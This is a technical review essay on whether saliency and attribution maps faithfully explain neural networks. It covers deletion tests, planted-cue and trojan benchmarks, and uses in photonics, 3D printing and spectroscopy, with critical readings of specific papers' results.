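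*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, still favours blurred maps. ROAD's fill also relies on pixels resembling their neighbours. That is reasonable for most photographs, but the grains of a speckle pattern may be only a few pixels wide, and a smooth patch among them could be as unlike the network's training images as a grey one.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed how much the result of a deletion test can depend on the fill, even when everything else stays fixed. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and ran deletion tests on 116 test cases. They filled the deleted patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. Transformers also allow a cleaner option, attention masking, which leaves the chosen patches out of the computation.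 The scores below are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, an explanation method for transformers, combines gradients with the network's internal attention weights.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
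| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order, by 0.347 to 0.355, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.336 to 0.512, and HiResCAM was also clearly better than random. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans. The black-fill scores are close to 0.33, the approximate confidence of a network guessing among three classes, which suggests that a few such patches were enough to ruin the prediction wherever they fell.

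Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. The top of the ranking changed only slightly, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were within each other's margins of error throughout. More seriously, someone who had tried only black fill would have concluded that all the maps were nearly worthless. The network was right in only 57% of cases, and it is uncertain whether the figures would hold for a more accurate one. Attention masking also cannot be used with an ordinary convolutional network, which needs a value at every pixel.

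Deletion and insertion can disagree as well. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested maps for convolutional networks that outline objects in photographs. A method that masks regions and records the fall in confidence did best on deletion, but its maps were the least stable when the image changed slightly. A gradient method similar to HiResCAM was the fastest and most stable, and one similar to Grad-CAM did best on insertion, where broad maps tended to score higher. The masking method had an advantage on deletion because it chooses pixels by nearly the same procedure as the test. Its success shows that the two procedures agree, but is weaker evidence that its maps would predict the effect of some other change, such as moving the object.

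### Planted cues and trojans

Researchers can learn what a network uses, without relying on deletion, by planting a cue in the images. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues first reassign the labels so that the original content of the images no longer predicts them, and then add a change that does. Suppose half of a set of bird photographs get the label A at random, the other half get the label B, and every A photograph gets a watermark. No network can exceed 50% accuracy on new photographs by using the birds alone. One that reaches 95% must be using the watermark, so an attribution map that mostly highlights feathers is wrong. The researchers found several deficiencies in attribution maps under these conditions and recommended that designers test new methods on such data before anyone relies on them.

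In that experiment, the person judging the map knows where to look, but an auditor usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also from 2022. They trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted cue and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know the cue. They tried attribution maps, concept activation vectors and rankings of the most influential training images. None was effective, and cues without a visible shape, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to find. The maps also falsely suggested that networks depended on the cue when they did not.

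Part of the trouble is that attribution maps can only mark what is in the image. If the auditor's test images do not contain the cue, no map of them can reveal it. If the cue affects the whole image, as a blur does, a coloured patch cannot show it. This limits the use of maps for finding shortcuts, which is where engineers most need them to be faithful. A map can support a suspicion that the auditor already has, but a series of unremarkable maps does not mean that the network is free of shortcuts.

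In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues built a benchmark around the same difficulty. They planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet network. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network output a chosen class whenever a certain trigger appears. The triggers were small patches, styles that covered the whole image, or ordinary objects. The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the trigger, which is an unrealistic advantage, but the maps still often failed to single it out.

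They then tried seven methods that synthesise images, as feature visualisation does. These need no example of the trigger, because they search for whatever makes the network respond. People tried to identify the trigger from the synthetic images, which is closer to a real audit. Success varied widely, and the researchers added two improved variants of the best method. Entrants in a 2024 public competition on the benchmark set a new record, but the organisers concluded that it remains hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably. Trojans are also sharp rules that somebody trained into the network on purpose. Shortcuts that arise by themselves may be weaker and may mix with legitimate evidence, so a method that finds trojans would not be guaranteed to find these shortcuts.

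### Images built to have a known answer

Researchers can also build the whole collection of images themselves. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs computer-drawn scenes of simple solids with questions such as what colour a certain cube is. A network that answers correctly should have used the cube, so the cube's outline serves as the correct explanation map. Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods this way, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons based on other tests.

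FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, draws cartoon birds from separate parts. It can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no hole in the picture. Domeniconi and colleagues describe its overall score as the average of three measures: whether the explanation map covers the parts the prediction needs, whether the importance it gives each part agrees with the change in output when that part is removed, and whether it moves to the right parts when the user asks about another class.

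Mamalakis and colleagues made a geoscience benchmark from artificial fields that resemble maps of sea surface temperature. The quantity to predict is a sum of functions, one for each point on the map, so each point's contribution is known exactly. This suits scientists who want contributions rather than outlines. The task is also easier than many real ones, because the points don't interact and so there are no joint effects to divide among them. In a related study of convolutional networks, they found that some methods ignored inputs with the value zero, the same problem as with the black ball, and that others could not distinguish positive from negative contributions.

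Domeniconi and colleagues used artificial images to evaluate common quality scores for explanation maps. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded cartoon backgrounds and gave every class the same range of backgrounds, so that only the shape could predict the label. Four networks, one of them a transformer, reached about 99% accuracy. They then computed maps with ten methods and checked which scores agreed with the overlap between map and shape.

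Average Drop, the score that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to promote Grad-CAM++, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that marks every pixel gets the best possible score. A map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere also scored about as well as real maps on ImageNet photographs, presumably because a dimmed photograph is still easy to recognise. Both of these useless maps scored poorly on ROAD. On the artificial shapes, the researchers' own score, which combines ROAD with measures of how compact and stable a map is, agreed best. On FunnyBirds, ROAD alone did about as well.

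All these benchmarks use labels generated by a known rule, and they rely on the assumption that a highly accurate network has learned that rule. But a network could recognise a square from one corner, and a faithful map would then mark only that corner. Domeniconi and colleagues measure overlap by cosine similarity. If the square has 100 pixels and the map marks 25 of them with equal weight, the similarity is 0.5. A blob that evenly covers the whole square and another 100 pixels of background scores 0.71. The benchmark can be used reliably to reject a map that marks the background, but not to determine which part of the shape the network used.

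### Why the verdicts differ

The table shows results for the methods that appear in more than one kind of test. A dash means that none of the experiments described here gives a result.

| Method | Random weights or labels | Deletion without retraining | Deletion with retraining (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Weak on ImageNet | Worse than random order |
| SmoothGrad | Map changes | – | No better than random order |
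| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Weak on ImageNet | Worse than random order |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes on ImageNet; changes on made-up tasks | Strong on ImageNet | Worse than random order |
| LRP, several versions | Changes little | Strong on ImageNet | – |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Among the best on breast MRI, but near random with black fill | Among the best on CIFAR-10 |

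Grad-CAM has the best record, though it benefits from tests that favour smooth maps, and an individual Grad-CAM map can still be wrong. In the toy network with edges on the left and right, Grad-CAM for "right" marked the left column, which that score does not use. Random weights would change this map, so it would pass the randomisation test despite being wrong. Noise passes that test even more easily. Guided backpropagation can do well on deletion because it traces the main object in a photograph, which is usually what an ImageNet network needs. It may fail when the network relies on something else, which is when an engineer would want an explanation.

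The tests can also give conflicting results when a network is trained to produce better maps. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another with an extra objective, which rewarded the network if cropping or flipping a slice cropped or flipped its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Neither version used radiologists' tumour outlines in training.

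The extra objective moved the maps towards the tumours. The brightest point lay inside the outline in 36% of slices, up from 27%, and the share of the map's total inside it rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and both networks scored 0.57 on a third test that removes whole regions. The differences in the insertion and deletion scores were no larger than the usual variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues used one set of images and one random seed. The experiment therefore shows that the maps were better placed without being consistently more faithful, but it doesn't show that they became less faithful.

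These images need particular caution because earlier work had found that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from parts of the slice outside the tumour, given how the slices were selected and the anatomy they show. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right about 94% of the time or more, yet the brightest point of the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. A radiologist might call those maps failures, but they could equally be accurate if the network had learned to recognise the slice instead of the tumour.

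## Optical devices whose physics can check the explanation

For many devices, optical engineers can check an attribution map by altering the device's shape as the map suggests and solving Maxwell's equations, which govern how light behaves, for the new shape. This calculation provides independent evidence because it does not involve the network. Radiologists cannot make a similar check by removing a tumour from a patient. However, the calculation tests the map only indirectly, because the map is a claim about the network and the calculation tests a claim about the device.

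### Metal crosses and the antenna law

Yeung, Tsai and colleagues made an early attempt of this kind in *Elucidating the Behavior of Nanophotonic Structures Through Explainable Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020). They studied metamaterials, surfaces patterned so finely that the pattern largely determines which light they absorb. Each had a gold film at the bottom, a 200 nm layer of aluminium oxide, and a flat gold shape on top that repeated every 3.2 µm. They simulated 10,000 such structures at mid-infrared wavelengths from 4 to 12 µm and trained a convolutional network to predict the absorption spectrum, as 800 numbers, from a 40 × 40 grey image of the top shape. The training shapes were crosses, boxes, crosses with bars across the tips, and the inverse of each. A prediction took 0.27 seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a simulation.

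Yeung and colleagues explained the network's predictions with Deep SHAP, which approximates each pixel's Shapley value relative to a baseline image. One cross had arms 1.4 µm long and absorbed most strongly at a wavelength of 5.2 µm. In the SHAP maps of this cross for wavelengths from 6.0 to 8.8 µm, a region of negative values moved outwards along the arms as the wavelength increased. For a cross with 2.9 µm arms, the negative region moved inwards as the wavelength decreased. They concluded that the network had learned how arm length determines the wavelength of the absorption peak.

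Antenna theory predicts this relationship. Light drives a current back and forth along a metal arm, and the current is strongest when the arm is half as long as the wave travelling along it. That wave is shorter than the same light in air by a factor *n*, the effective index, so the peak should lie near λ = 2*nL* for an arm of length *L*. A constant *C* corrects for the phase shift at the ends of the arm:

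λ = 2nL + C

To test the maps, Yeung and colleagues turned the negative pixels into metal, which produced crosses with different arms. They fitted the law to these crosses and to a set of ordinary simulated ones. The fits gave *n* = 1.15 and *C* = 2.10 µm for the rebuilt crosses, and 1.13 and 2.21 µm for the ordinary ones. The two fits predict nearly the same peaks, at 5.32 and 5.37 µm for a 1.4 µm arm and at 8.77 and 8.76 µm for a 2.9 µm arm.

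The result is less impressive because of how the researchers chose the baselines. For a map at 8.0 µm, for example, the baseline was an image of a structure whose absorption already peaked at 8.0 µm. Deep SHAP should give zero to a pixel with the same value in both images, so if the baseline is a longer cross, colour can appear only where its arms extend past those of the shorter cross. Completeness also makes the total attribution there negative for any network that correctly predicts less absorption at 8.0 µm for the shorter cross.

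Turning the negative pixels into metal therefore comes close to copying the baseline onto the original image. The ordinary crosses in the comparison were the baseline images, so the fit mainly shows that the copies resembled the baselines. The antenna law adds little to the test, because almost any simulated cross would fall near the line, whatever map or network it came from. A harder test would use one baseline for all wavelengths, such as the average training image, so that the input did not already contain the desired arm length.

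The same procedure did worse on shapes that differed by more than the length of their arms. Yeung and colleagues started with an L-shaped resonator, which absorbs at 5.5 and 8.2 µm, and used an I-shaped one with a single peak at 6.3 µm as the baseline. The rebuilt shape had a single peak, but at 5.4 µm instead of 6.3 µm. In the opposite direction, they obtained two peaks, at 4.8 and 6.9 µm instead of 5.5 and 8.2 µm. They describe such discrepancies as minor, but an absorber designed for 8.2 µm would work poorly if it peaked at 6.9 µm.

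In the 8.8 µm map of the short cross, the top and left arms also had stronger negative values than the other two, although all four arms matter equally to the device. Yeung and colleagues attribute this to filters that respond mainly to edges. Another possible explanation is that all four arms of each training cross had the same length, so the network could have used only one or two of them. The uneven map would then be accurate. Lengthening one arm at a time and running the network on each image would show whether the network weighs the arms unequally or the map is wrong. If the network does weigh them unequally, its prediction should change more for the top arm than for the bottom one.

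Deep SHAP also does not account for dependence between pixels, which Yeung and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden important features. Under their fitted law, for example, a 2.9 µm antenna arm has its peak at about 8.8 µm. A one-pixel gap in the middle would leave two pieces of about 1.4 µm, each with a peak near 5.4 µm if they did not influence each other. The effect of that pixel depends on whether the rest of the arm is present, and a map with one number per pixel cannot show this.

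### Irregular shapes rebuilt from the map

Yeung and colleagues also tested four freeform resonators, whose irregular outlines have no simple formula like the antenna law. For each one, they chose an absorption peak and simulated two new shapes, one made mostly from the regions marked on the map as supporting absorption and the other mostly from those marked as suppressing it. In one case, the original absorbed 0.6 of the light at 7.8 µm, the shape made from supporting regions about 0.9, and the other shape about 0.1. Absorption changed in the same directions for the other three resonators, but by different amounts, and their peaks moved slightly.

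The increase to 0.9 is good evidence that the map contained useful information about the device. If the network had been wrong about those regions, or the map had misrepresented the network, the new shape would probably not have improved. The improvement is also somewhat surprising because the paper lists no freeform shapes in the training data. The fall to 0.1 is weaker evidence because a resonance depends on the whole shape, so removing a similar amount of metal at random might also have destroyed it. Comparing these results with those from randomly altered shapes would show how much of each change was due to the map.

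None of this directly tests whether the map was faithful, because a solver simulates the device, not the network. The missing step is to run the network on the rebuilt shapes, which takes less than a second. If both the predicted and the simulated absorption rose, the map would have identified a change that affects both the network's prediction and the device. If only the predicted absorption rose, the map would have been right about the network, but the network's prediction would have been physically wrong. If only the simulated absorption rose, the map would have been useful for design but wrong about the network.

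### Pixels and design features

*Explainable Encoder–Prediction–Reconstruction Framework for the Prediction of Metasurface Absorption Spectra* (2024) argues that pixel maps do not match how designers think. A designer chooses a material, a thickness and an outline, and wants to know which of these produced the absorption peak. According to the paper, even professionals cannot estimate the spectrum of a metasurface (a single thin layer of metamaterial) by looking at it. So they cannot judge a highlighted region as they could in a photograph of a dog.

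The paper's network receives three 64 × 64 grids that encode the plasma frequency of the metal (a property that governs its response to light), the refractive index of a non-metallic resonator, and the thickness of the insulating layer. All three grids also show the resonator's outline. One part of the network compresses the grids into a list of features, and another predicts the spectrum from that list. The researchers computed a SHAP value for each feature instead of each pixel. To find out what a feature meant, they changed its value and had a separate network redraw the structure.

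In the thickness grid, the pixel map often highlighted a strip along the top edge of the image, where there was no resonator. The researchers found a feature that explains this. It tracked the thickness of the insulating layer in both types of structure and used mainly that strip. Every valid pixel in the thickness grid holds the same number, and the resonator rarely covers the top edge, so the network could read the thickness there. The pixel map was probably faithful, but a designer who didn't know how the images were encoded would have thought it was broken.

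Features can also be hard to interpret. One feature combined the type of structure, the material, the thickness and the outline. Another changed the type of structure only when the researchers multiplied its value by 14, which may be far outside the range that real structures produce. Four features with small SHAP values had little visible effect on the outline individually, but together they turned a solid square into a hollow one. The names of the features also depend on the redrawing network, which the researchers trained separately. That network can show that a feature contains information about thickness, but showing that the spectrum predictor uses the information in the same way requires another test.

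### Explanations as design advice

In *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques*, Pira, Antony and colleagues (2025) used explanations to improve a mode multiplexer, a device that merges light from two narrow channels on a chip into different patterns, or modes, of one wider channel. Software can design such a device by starting from a random layout and adjusting it until enough light arrives in the right mode. The resulting shapes look arbitrary, and some work over a much wider range of wavelengths than others, for no obvious reason.

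The researchers designed 329 multiplexers in this way, selected 110 with low bandwidth and 111 with high bandwidth, and trained a convolutional network to tell them apart. They applied LIME and averaged its maps for each group. The average map for low-bandwidth devices highlighted gaps and small etched details. In simulations, light leaked through such gaps at wavelengths away from the centre of the range. When the researchers removed several of these details from one device by hand, its bandwidth rose from 84 nm in one mode and 76 nm in the other to more than 200 nm in both. The device also lost more light at its central wavelength.

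They then started the design software from a plain V-shape without gaps. All 20 of the resulting devices exceeded 200 nm in both modes, compared with seven of the original 329. Losses at the central wavelength also fell. The difference is too large to be chance, so the V-shape is a better starting point than a random layout.

It is harder to tell whether the explanation was necessary. The researchers chose the V-shape after looking at the maps, and they did not report results for another gap-free starting shape chosen without the maps. The simulated fields also showed the leaks, so an engineer might have reached the same idea without training a network. The success is also weak evidence that the maps were faithful, since an inaccurate map could still have drawn attention to gaps. Pira and colleagues have not yet fabricated the devices and describe the work as a proof of concept.

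Studies in this field often omit comparisons. In *From proof of concept to practice*, An and Jiang (2026) read 100 highly cited studies on machine learning and optical metasurfaces. Only 27% compared their method with a conventional workflow, and 18% evaluated both workflows quantitatively. Half of these studies included measurements of a real device, compared with about 36% in the wider literature. An explanation-guided design therefore needs two comparisons that authors often omit, one with the best conventional method and one with the same procedure without the explanation.

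### An optical classifier with an exact account

Some optical classifiers are simple enough to explain with a formula. In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) simulated one that encodes a picture as a light field, sends it through lenses, a filter and four patterned glass plates, and measures the light on 128 regions of a camera. The filter performs a convolution, but the device has no ReLU or other non-linear step before the camera. The light field reaching the camera is therefore the sum of the fields from different parts of the picture.

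A complex number describes the strength and phase of the field at each point. Let *u*ᵣ(*x*) be the field that the encoded value *x* would produce on its own at camera region *r*. The total field there is *E*ᵣ = Σₓ *u*ᵣ(*x*). The camera records its squared size, which splits into one term for each encoded value:

Iᵣ = |Eᵣ|² = Σₓ Re[uᵣ(x)* Eᵣ]

The asterisk inside the brackets stands for the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase, and Re takes the real part. Each of ten classes has 12 or 13 of the 128 regions, and its class probability *P* is the fraction of the detected light that falls on them. An input that carried no information would give the class a share *b* of about 0.1, in proportion to its number of regions. If *Z* is all the detected light, then

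P − b = (1/Z) Σᵣ Wᵣ Iᵣ

where *W*ᵣ is 1 − *b* for the class's own regions and −*b* for all others. Inserting the expression for *I*ᵣ gives the evidence from each encoded value:

e(x) = (1/Z) Σᵣ Wᵣ Re[uᵣ(x)* Eᵣ], and therefore Σₓ e(x) = P − b

For example, suppose a device encodes two values, 0.8 and 0.6, and has two camera regions, one for each class. The field is (0.8 + 0.6)/√2 at the first region and (0.8 − 0.6)/√2 at the second, so the regions receive 0.98 and 0.02 of the light. With *b* = 0.5, the first class has 0.48 more than its uninformative share. Either value alone would divide its light equally between the regions, so all the evidence comes from interference between the two values. The formula splits this equally, giving each value 0.24. Removing either value would lower the probability by the full 0.48, so an occlusion map would count the same effect twice.

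As with other complete attributions, the parts add up exactly to the total, but other divisions would too. Tongloy and Jomtarak point out that their equal division agrees with Shapley values and with Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, provided that *Z* stays fixed. The division explains the measured share of the light, but not the confidence that the software then calculates from that share.

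The map also explains the encoded values rather than the original pixels. Before the light enters the device, software subtracts the picture's average red, green and blue and puts these averages in a separate part of the field. This gives dark details as much weight as bright ones, but evidence from the averages cannot be assigned to any pixel. A printed map can therefore omit this evidence, which in 26% of the test pictures was larger in magnitude than *P* − *b*, the total the map is supposed to explain. Changing one original pixel also changes the averages and the scaling, and therefore the encoded values of the entire picture.

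In a deletion test on 300 photographs from ten classes, Tongloy and Jomtarak set the 5% of pixels with the most evidence for the correct class to the picture's average colour. Accuracy fell from 73% to 9%. Deleting random pixels left it at 71%, and deleting those that carried the most light left it at 55%. Occlusion and gradient × input also reduced it to 9%. Gradient × input had to, because with *Z* fixed it is exactly twice the evidence. The test shows that the map ranks pixels well, but not that it ranks them better than existing methods do. The test also covers only one trained version of the classifier. Versions trained from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their maps agreed much better on large blocks than on single pixels.

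The maps helped reveal a shortcut in a quantum version that Tongloy and Jomtarak had also simulated, in which the amplitudes of a quantum state replace the light field and the same formula applies. This version's evidence for "leopard" lay along the top edge of the pictures, and the leopard photographs turned out to have a dark frame. In the median leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel border that covered 23% of the area. Blanking the border reduced accuracy on leopards to 10% and overall accuracy from 62% to 47%. Leopards made up a tenth of the test pictures and can account for at most nine of those fifteen points, so blanking the border also reduced accuracy on other classes. Either those classes used the border too, or blanking it disturbed the classifier in some other way.

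The researchers trimmed 4% from each side of the pictures and retrained the classifier, this time also with random crops. The border's share of the leopard evidence fell to 17%. Because they had found the frame in test pictures and kept testing on them, they treat all their later results on this collection as exploratory. The training pictures showed the same frame, which supports the diagnosis but does not provide a fresh test set.

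The same formula can be used to measure a map on the device. The camera records the whole picture, then one block alone, then everything except that block. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the weighted sums Σᵣ *W*ᵣ*I*ᵣ for these three frames, the block's evidence is (*S*₁ + *S*₂ − *S*₃)/(2*Z*). In the example with two values, this gives (0.48 + 0 − 0)/2 = 0.24. A full map of 32 × 32 blocks takes 2,049 frames. The evidence from all the blocks must add up to *P* − *b*, which provides a check on the measurement. When the laser power varied randomly by 1% from frame to frame, the map of a sailing boat added up to −0.141 instead of 0.038.

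So far, the optical bench exists only in simulation. A second optics program reproduced the maps with correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 on 13 pictures, but like the first, it assumes idealised lenses and thin plates. A real bench would need its plates aligned to within about a micrometre. For the quantum version, Tongloy and Jomtarak measured maps on an IBM chip. Each map had only four blocks, and across 30 random pictures the measured maps had a correlation of 0.88 with the exact ones. Spreading the evidence in proportion to the light in each block would have given a correlation of 0.42.

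The simulated optical classifier can be explained exactly, but it was less accurate than a small convolutional network, averaging 72.3% over three training runs against the network's 85.4% on the same pictures. The formula would not work for that network, because its non-linear steps prevent the contributions of different pixels from simply adding up.

### Tidy maps of 3D-printed lattices

In *Coupled Physics-Gated Adaptation*, Eftekharifar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used physical reasoning to interpret maps of a more complicated process. Their printer hardens liquid resin with projected light, layer by layer. Some of the resin never reacts, and the amount depends on how the light spreads and how oxygen, which inhibits the reaction, moves through the liquid. The researchers printed 648 small lattices, washed out the unreacted resin with a solvent, and recorded the fraction of the mass that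 remained. They trained three-dimensional convolutional networks to predict this fraction from the projected images, copies blurred to imitate the spread of light and oxygen, and six numbers such as layer height.

Two designs did about equally well. The first used the six numbers at every stage of the image processing and explained 78.1% of the variance on 130 test objects. The second used them only near the end and explained 76.8%. With so few test objects, this difference may be due to chance. The researchers preferred the second design, partly because its gradient maps were cleaner and followed the solid parts of the lattice more closely. But cleaner maps are not a good reason to trust the second design more, because a diffuse map can accurately reflect a network that uses information from many places.

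Eftekharifar and colleagues also compared the gradient maps with occlusion maps, and the two conflict. In lattices with thick struts, the preferred network's gradient maps emphasised the surfaces, while its occlusion maps emphasised the solid core. In lattices with thin struts, the gradient maps emphasised the struts, while the occlusion maps emphasised the surfaces and the empty space between them. The researchers give physical reasons for each pattern, such as the movement of oxygen near surfaces and the build-up of heat inside thick parts. These effects may all be real, but if two opposite maps can both be explained physically, a physical explanation cannot show which map is right about the network.

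The two methods measure different things, so they need not agree. The occlusion result also depends on the shade of the patch. Solid material is white in the projected images, so a black patch over an empty region changes nothing, while a lighter patch adds material. The effects were also small. The researchers call shifts of more than 0.010 in the prediction large, but the network's average error was 0.020.

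Eftekharifar and colleagues' reading of the network's internal settings has a similar weakness. The preferred network scales its image features according to the six numbers, and the average scaling factor rose with the number describing the lattice's repeating unit (a correlation of 0.44). In the other network it fell (−0.50). They treat both trends as physically plausible. But a scaling factor has no fixed meaning on its own, because halving it and doubling the weights in the next layer leaves the prediction unchanged.

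The study measured only one value for each object, so its measurements could not show which part of a lattice mattered. The gradient maps marked solid regions, which were already visible in the input as white shapes on a dark background. An edge detector, which uses no chemical information, would also have found the boundaries between solid and empty space. A randomisation test would show how much of the pattern came from training. To test the chemical interpretation, the researchers could print pairs of lattices with identical struts but different gaps between them and check whether the measured fraction changes as the network predicts.

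## Spectra, speckle patterns and interferometer data

Researchers can compare a map of a spectrum with published tables of which substances absorb or emit at each wavelength or photon energy, but agreement shows only that the map is plausible. This check was not available for the printed lattices. Positions in interferometer data have a looser physical meaning than positions in a spectrum, and positions in a speckle pattern have almost none.

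### Absorption lines in gas mixtures

Gases absorb infrared light at characteristic wavenumbers (the number of waves per centimetre, written cm⁻¹). In *Deep Learning for Gas Sensing via Infrared Spectroscopy*, Chowdhury and Oehlschlaeger (2024) trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to identify the gases in a mixture from its absorption spectrum. They simulated mixtures of up to three gases in air, chosen from ten that include water vapour, methane and ammonia, using line data from HITRAN, a standard database. On noisy test spectra, the network was 97% accurate overall across the full range of 400–4,000 cm⁻¹ and between 82% and 97% accurate in narrower ranges.

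They then computed Grad-CAM maps for four example spectra, two simulated and two assembled from laboratory measurements of pure gases. For water vapour with nitrous oxide, the map highlighted several nitrous oxide lines below 1,320 cm⁻¹ and several water lines between 1,350 and 1,500 cm⁻¹. For methane, sulphur dioxide and ammonia, it highlighted isolated methane lines below 1,310 cm⁻¹, isolated ammonia lines above 1,450 cm⁻¹, and the broad sulphur dioxide band between them, which appeared in one even colour. The highlighted wavenumbers match known absorption, as far as one can judge by eye from four examples.

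The match is easy to achieve, however, because nearly all the strong absorption in these spectra comes from the gases in the mixture. A copy of the spectrum itself would match the tables just as well. The network also has 175 outputs, one for each combination of gases. A map for "water and nitrous oxide" explains the score of the combination, and the reader assigns one line to water and another to nitrous oxide. The combination also implies that there is no methane, and the evidence for that is in the part of the spectrum where methane would have absorbed, which may look empty.

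Simulated mixtures allow a much better test because Chowdhury and Oehlschlaeger made each one by adding the spectra of pure gases. They could subtract the nitrous oxide spectrum and check whether the output changes to "water". Subtracting one line at a time would show which lines the output depends on. The test would be most informative where the spectra of different gases overlap, as those of nitrous oxide and methane do between 1,000 and 1,500 cm⁻¹. In that range, the network detected nitrous oxide in only 52% of the spectra that contained it.

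### Gradient averaging and a wide range of counts

A gamma-ray spectrum records how many photons arrived at each energy, and the lowest energies can have more than a hundred times as many counts as the rest. Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, found that Grad-CAM often gave nonsensical maps of such spectra. They used a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones to look for 24 kinds of radioactive source in simulated measurements from a city. The simulation tags every photon with its origin, so the researchers could see which counts came from the source and which from the background.

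They traced the problem to the step where Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all positions. Suppose a filter's response is 0 at low energies and 5 at a peak, and the derivatives of the class score at those two positions are −30 and 2. The average is −14, so Grad-CAM multiplies the peak by −14, gets −70 and removes it because it is negative. The peak is lost because of one extreme derivative at a position where the filter did not respond. The earlier two-position example had the same fault, but it is more severe here because a wide range of counts can produce very uneven derivatives.

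Bandstra and colleagues skipped the averaging and multiplied each response by its own derivative, which amounts to HiResCAM with the negative values removed. In the example, this gives 0 at low energies and 10 at the peak. HiResCAM's guarantee of exactness does not apply because three fully connected layers follow the last convolution.

For a spectrum containing caesium-137, the modified Grad-CAM marked the region around 662 keV, where that isotope emits. The plain gradient, LIME and Kernel SHAP (a version of LIME whose weights approximate Shapley values) marked it too. For thallium-201, most of the counts lay between 40 and 80 keV. LIME and Kernel SHAP marked 60–80 keV, but the modified Grad-CAM marked only energies below 40 keV. Bandstra and colleagues suspect that large gradients at the lowest energies still dominated its map.

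The way they drew the map may be part of the explanation. Their filters use no padding, so the first of the 215 positions in the last feature maps covers the first 42 of the spectrum's 256 bins. Those bins run from 15 to about 150 keV, with the middle near 65 keV. The paper describes stretching the 215 positions evenly over the 256 bins, which puts the first one at about 15 keV instead. A highlight drawn below 40 keV therefore belongs to windows centred between roughly 65 and 100 keV, each of which covers the whole range where thallium was strongest. The shift is small near the middle of the spectrum, where a window centred on 662 keV would appear at about 630 keV. The thallium map may therefore have been better than it looked, and drawing each position at the centre of its window would settle whether it was.

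LIME and Kernel SHAP also needed a change, because they have to fill the parts of the spectrum that they mask. Filling a gap with the average of the whole spectrum can create a false peak. Bandstra and colleagues instead used the average background, scaled so that the masked stretch kept its total count. In trials with 20,000 random masks, this disturbed the class scores least. With this scaling, however, masking only four bins on top of a broad peak leaves most of the extra counts in place, so the peak loses its shape there but not its height.

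Their most persuasive example compares two isotopes. The network gave iodine-131, the correct answer, a confidence of 88.5% and barium-133 a confidence of 9.0%. The strongest lines of the two, at 364 and 356 keV, are too close for the detector to separate, and both Kernel SHAP maps marked that region. To find the difference, Bandstra and colleagues combined the map φ₁ for iodine with the map φ₂ for barium:

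contrast = [(φ₂ · φ₁)/(φ₁ · φ₁)] φ₁ − φ₂

The result favoured iodine at 600–650 keV, where iodine has a line at 637 keV and barium has none. It favoured barium at 250–300 keV, where barium's lines are more prominent. This pattern depends on minor peaks and on which isotope each one supports, so a copy of the spectrum would not have shown it. However, the formula would give zero contrast everywhere if φ₂ were exactly half of φ₁, even though the two scores could differ greatly. The plain difference φ₁ − φ₂ would not be zero everywhere in that case, and it would also cancel any arbitrary amount that the network adds to both class scores.

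### A measure made for Raman spectra

The averaging fault also appeared in Raman spectroscopy. Chin, Chang and Chao (2025), in *Interpretable Multiscale Convolutional Neural Network for Classification and Feature Visualization*, trained a network to detect a fragment of cholera toxin on cell membranes. At the lowest concentration, the treated and untreated membranes did not differ significantly at any peak the researchers tested. The network passes the spectrum through three parallel sets of filters, 21, 63 and 152 cm⁻¹ wide, to suit narrow peaks, broader bands and clusters of bands.

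Grad-CAM strongly highlighted 1,500–1,650 cm⁻¹ for the treated membranes, but the other maps did not. Chin and colleagues inspected the feature maps one by one. In several, the derivatives were positive below 1,450 cm⁻¹ and negative between 1,500 and 1,650 cm⁻¹. The derivatives in each of these feature maps had a positive sum, so Grad-CAM gave the whole feature map a positive weight and wrongly showed the evidence against the toxin at 1,500–1,650 cm⁻¹ as evidence for it.

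Their replacement, Grad-AM, keeps the derivative at each wavenumber and uses only the sign of the filter's response:

G(i) = ReLU( Σₖ sign(Aₖ(i)) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i) )

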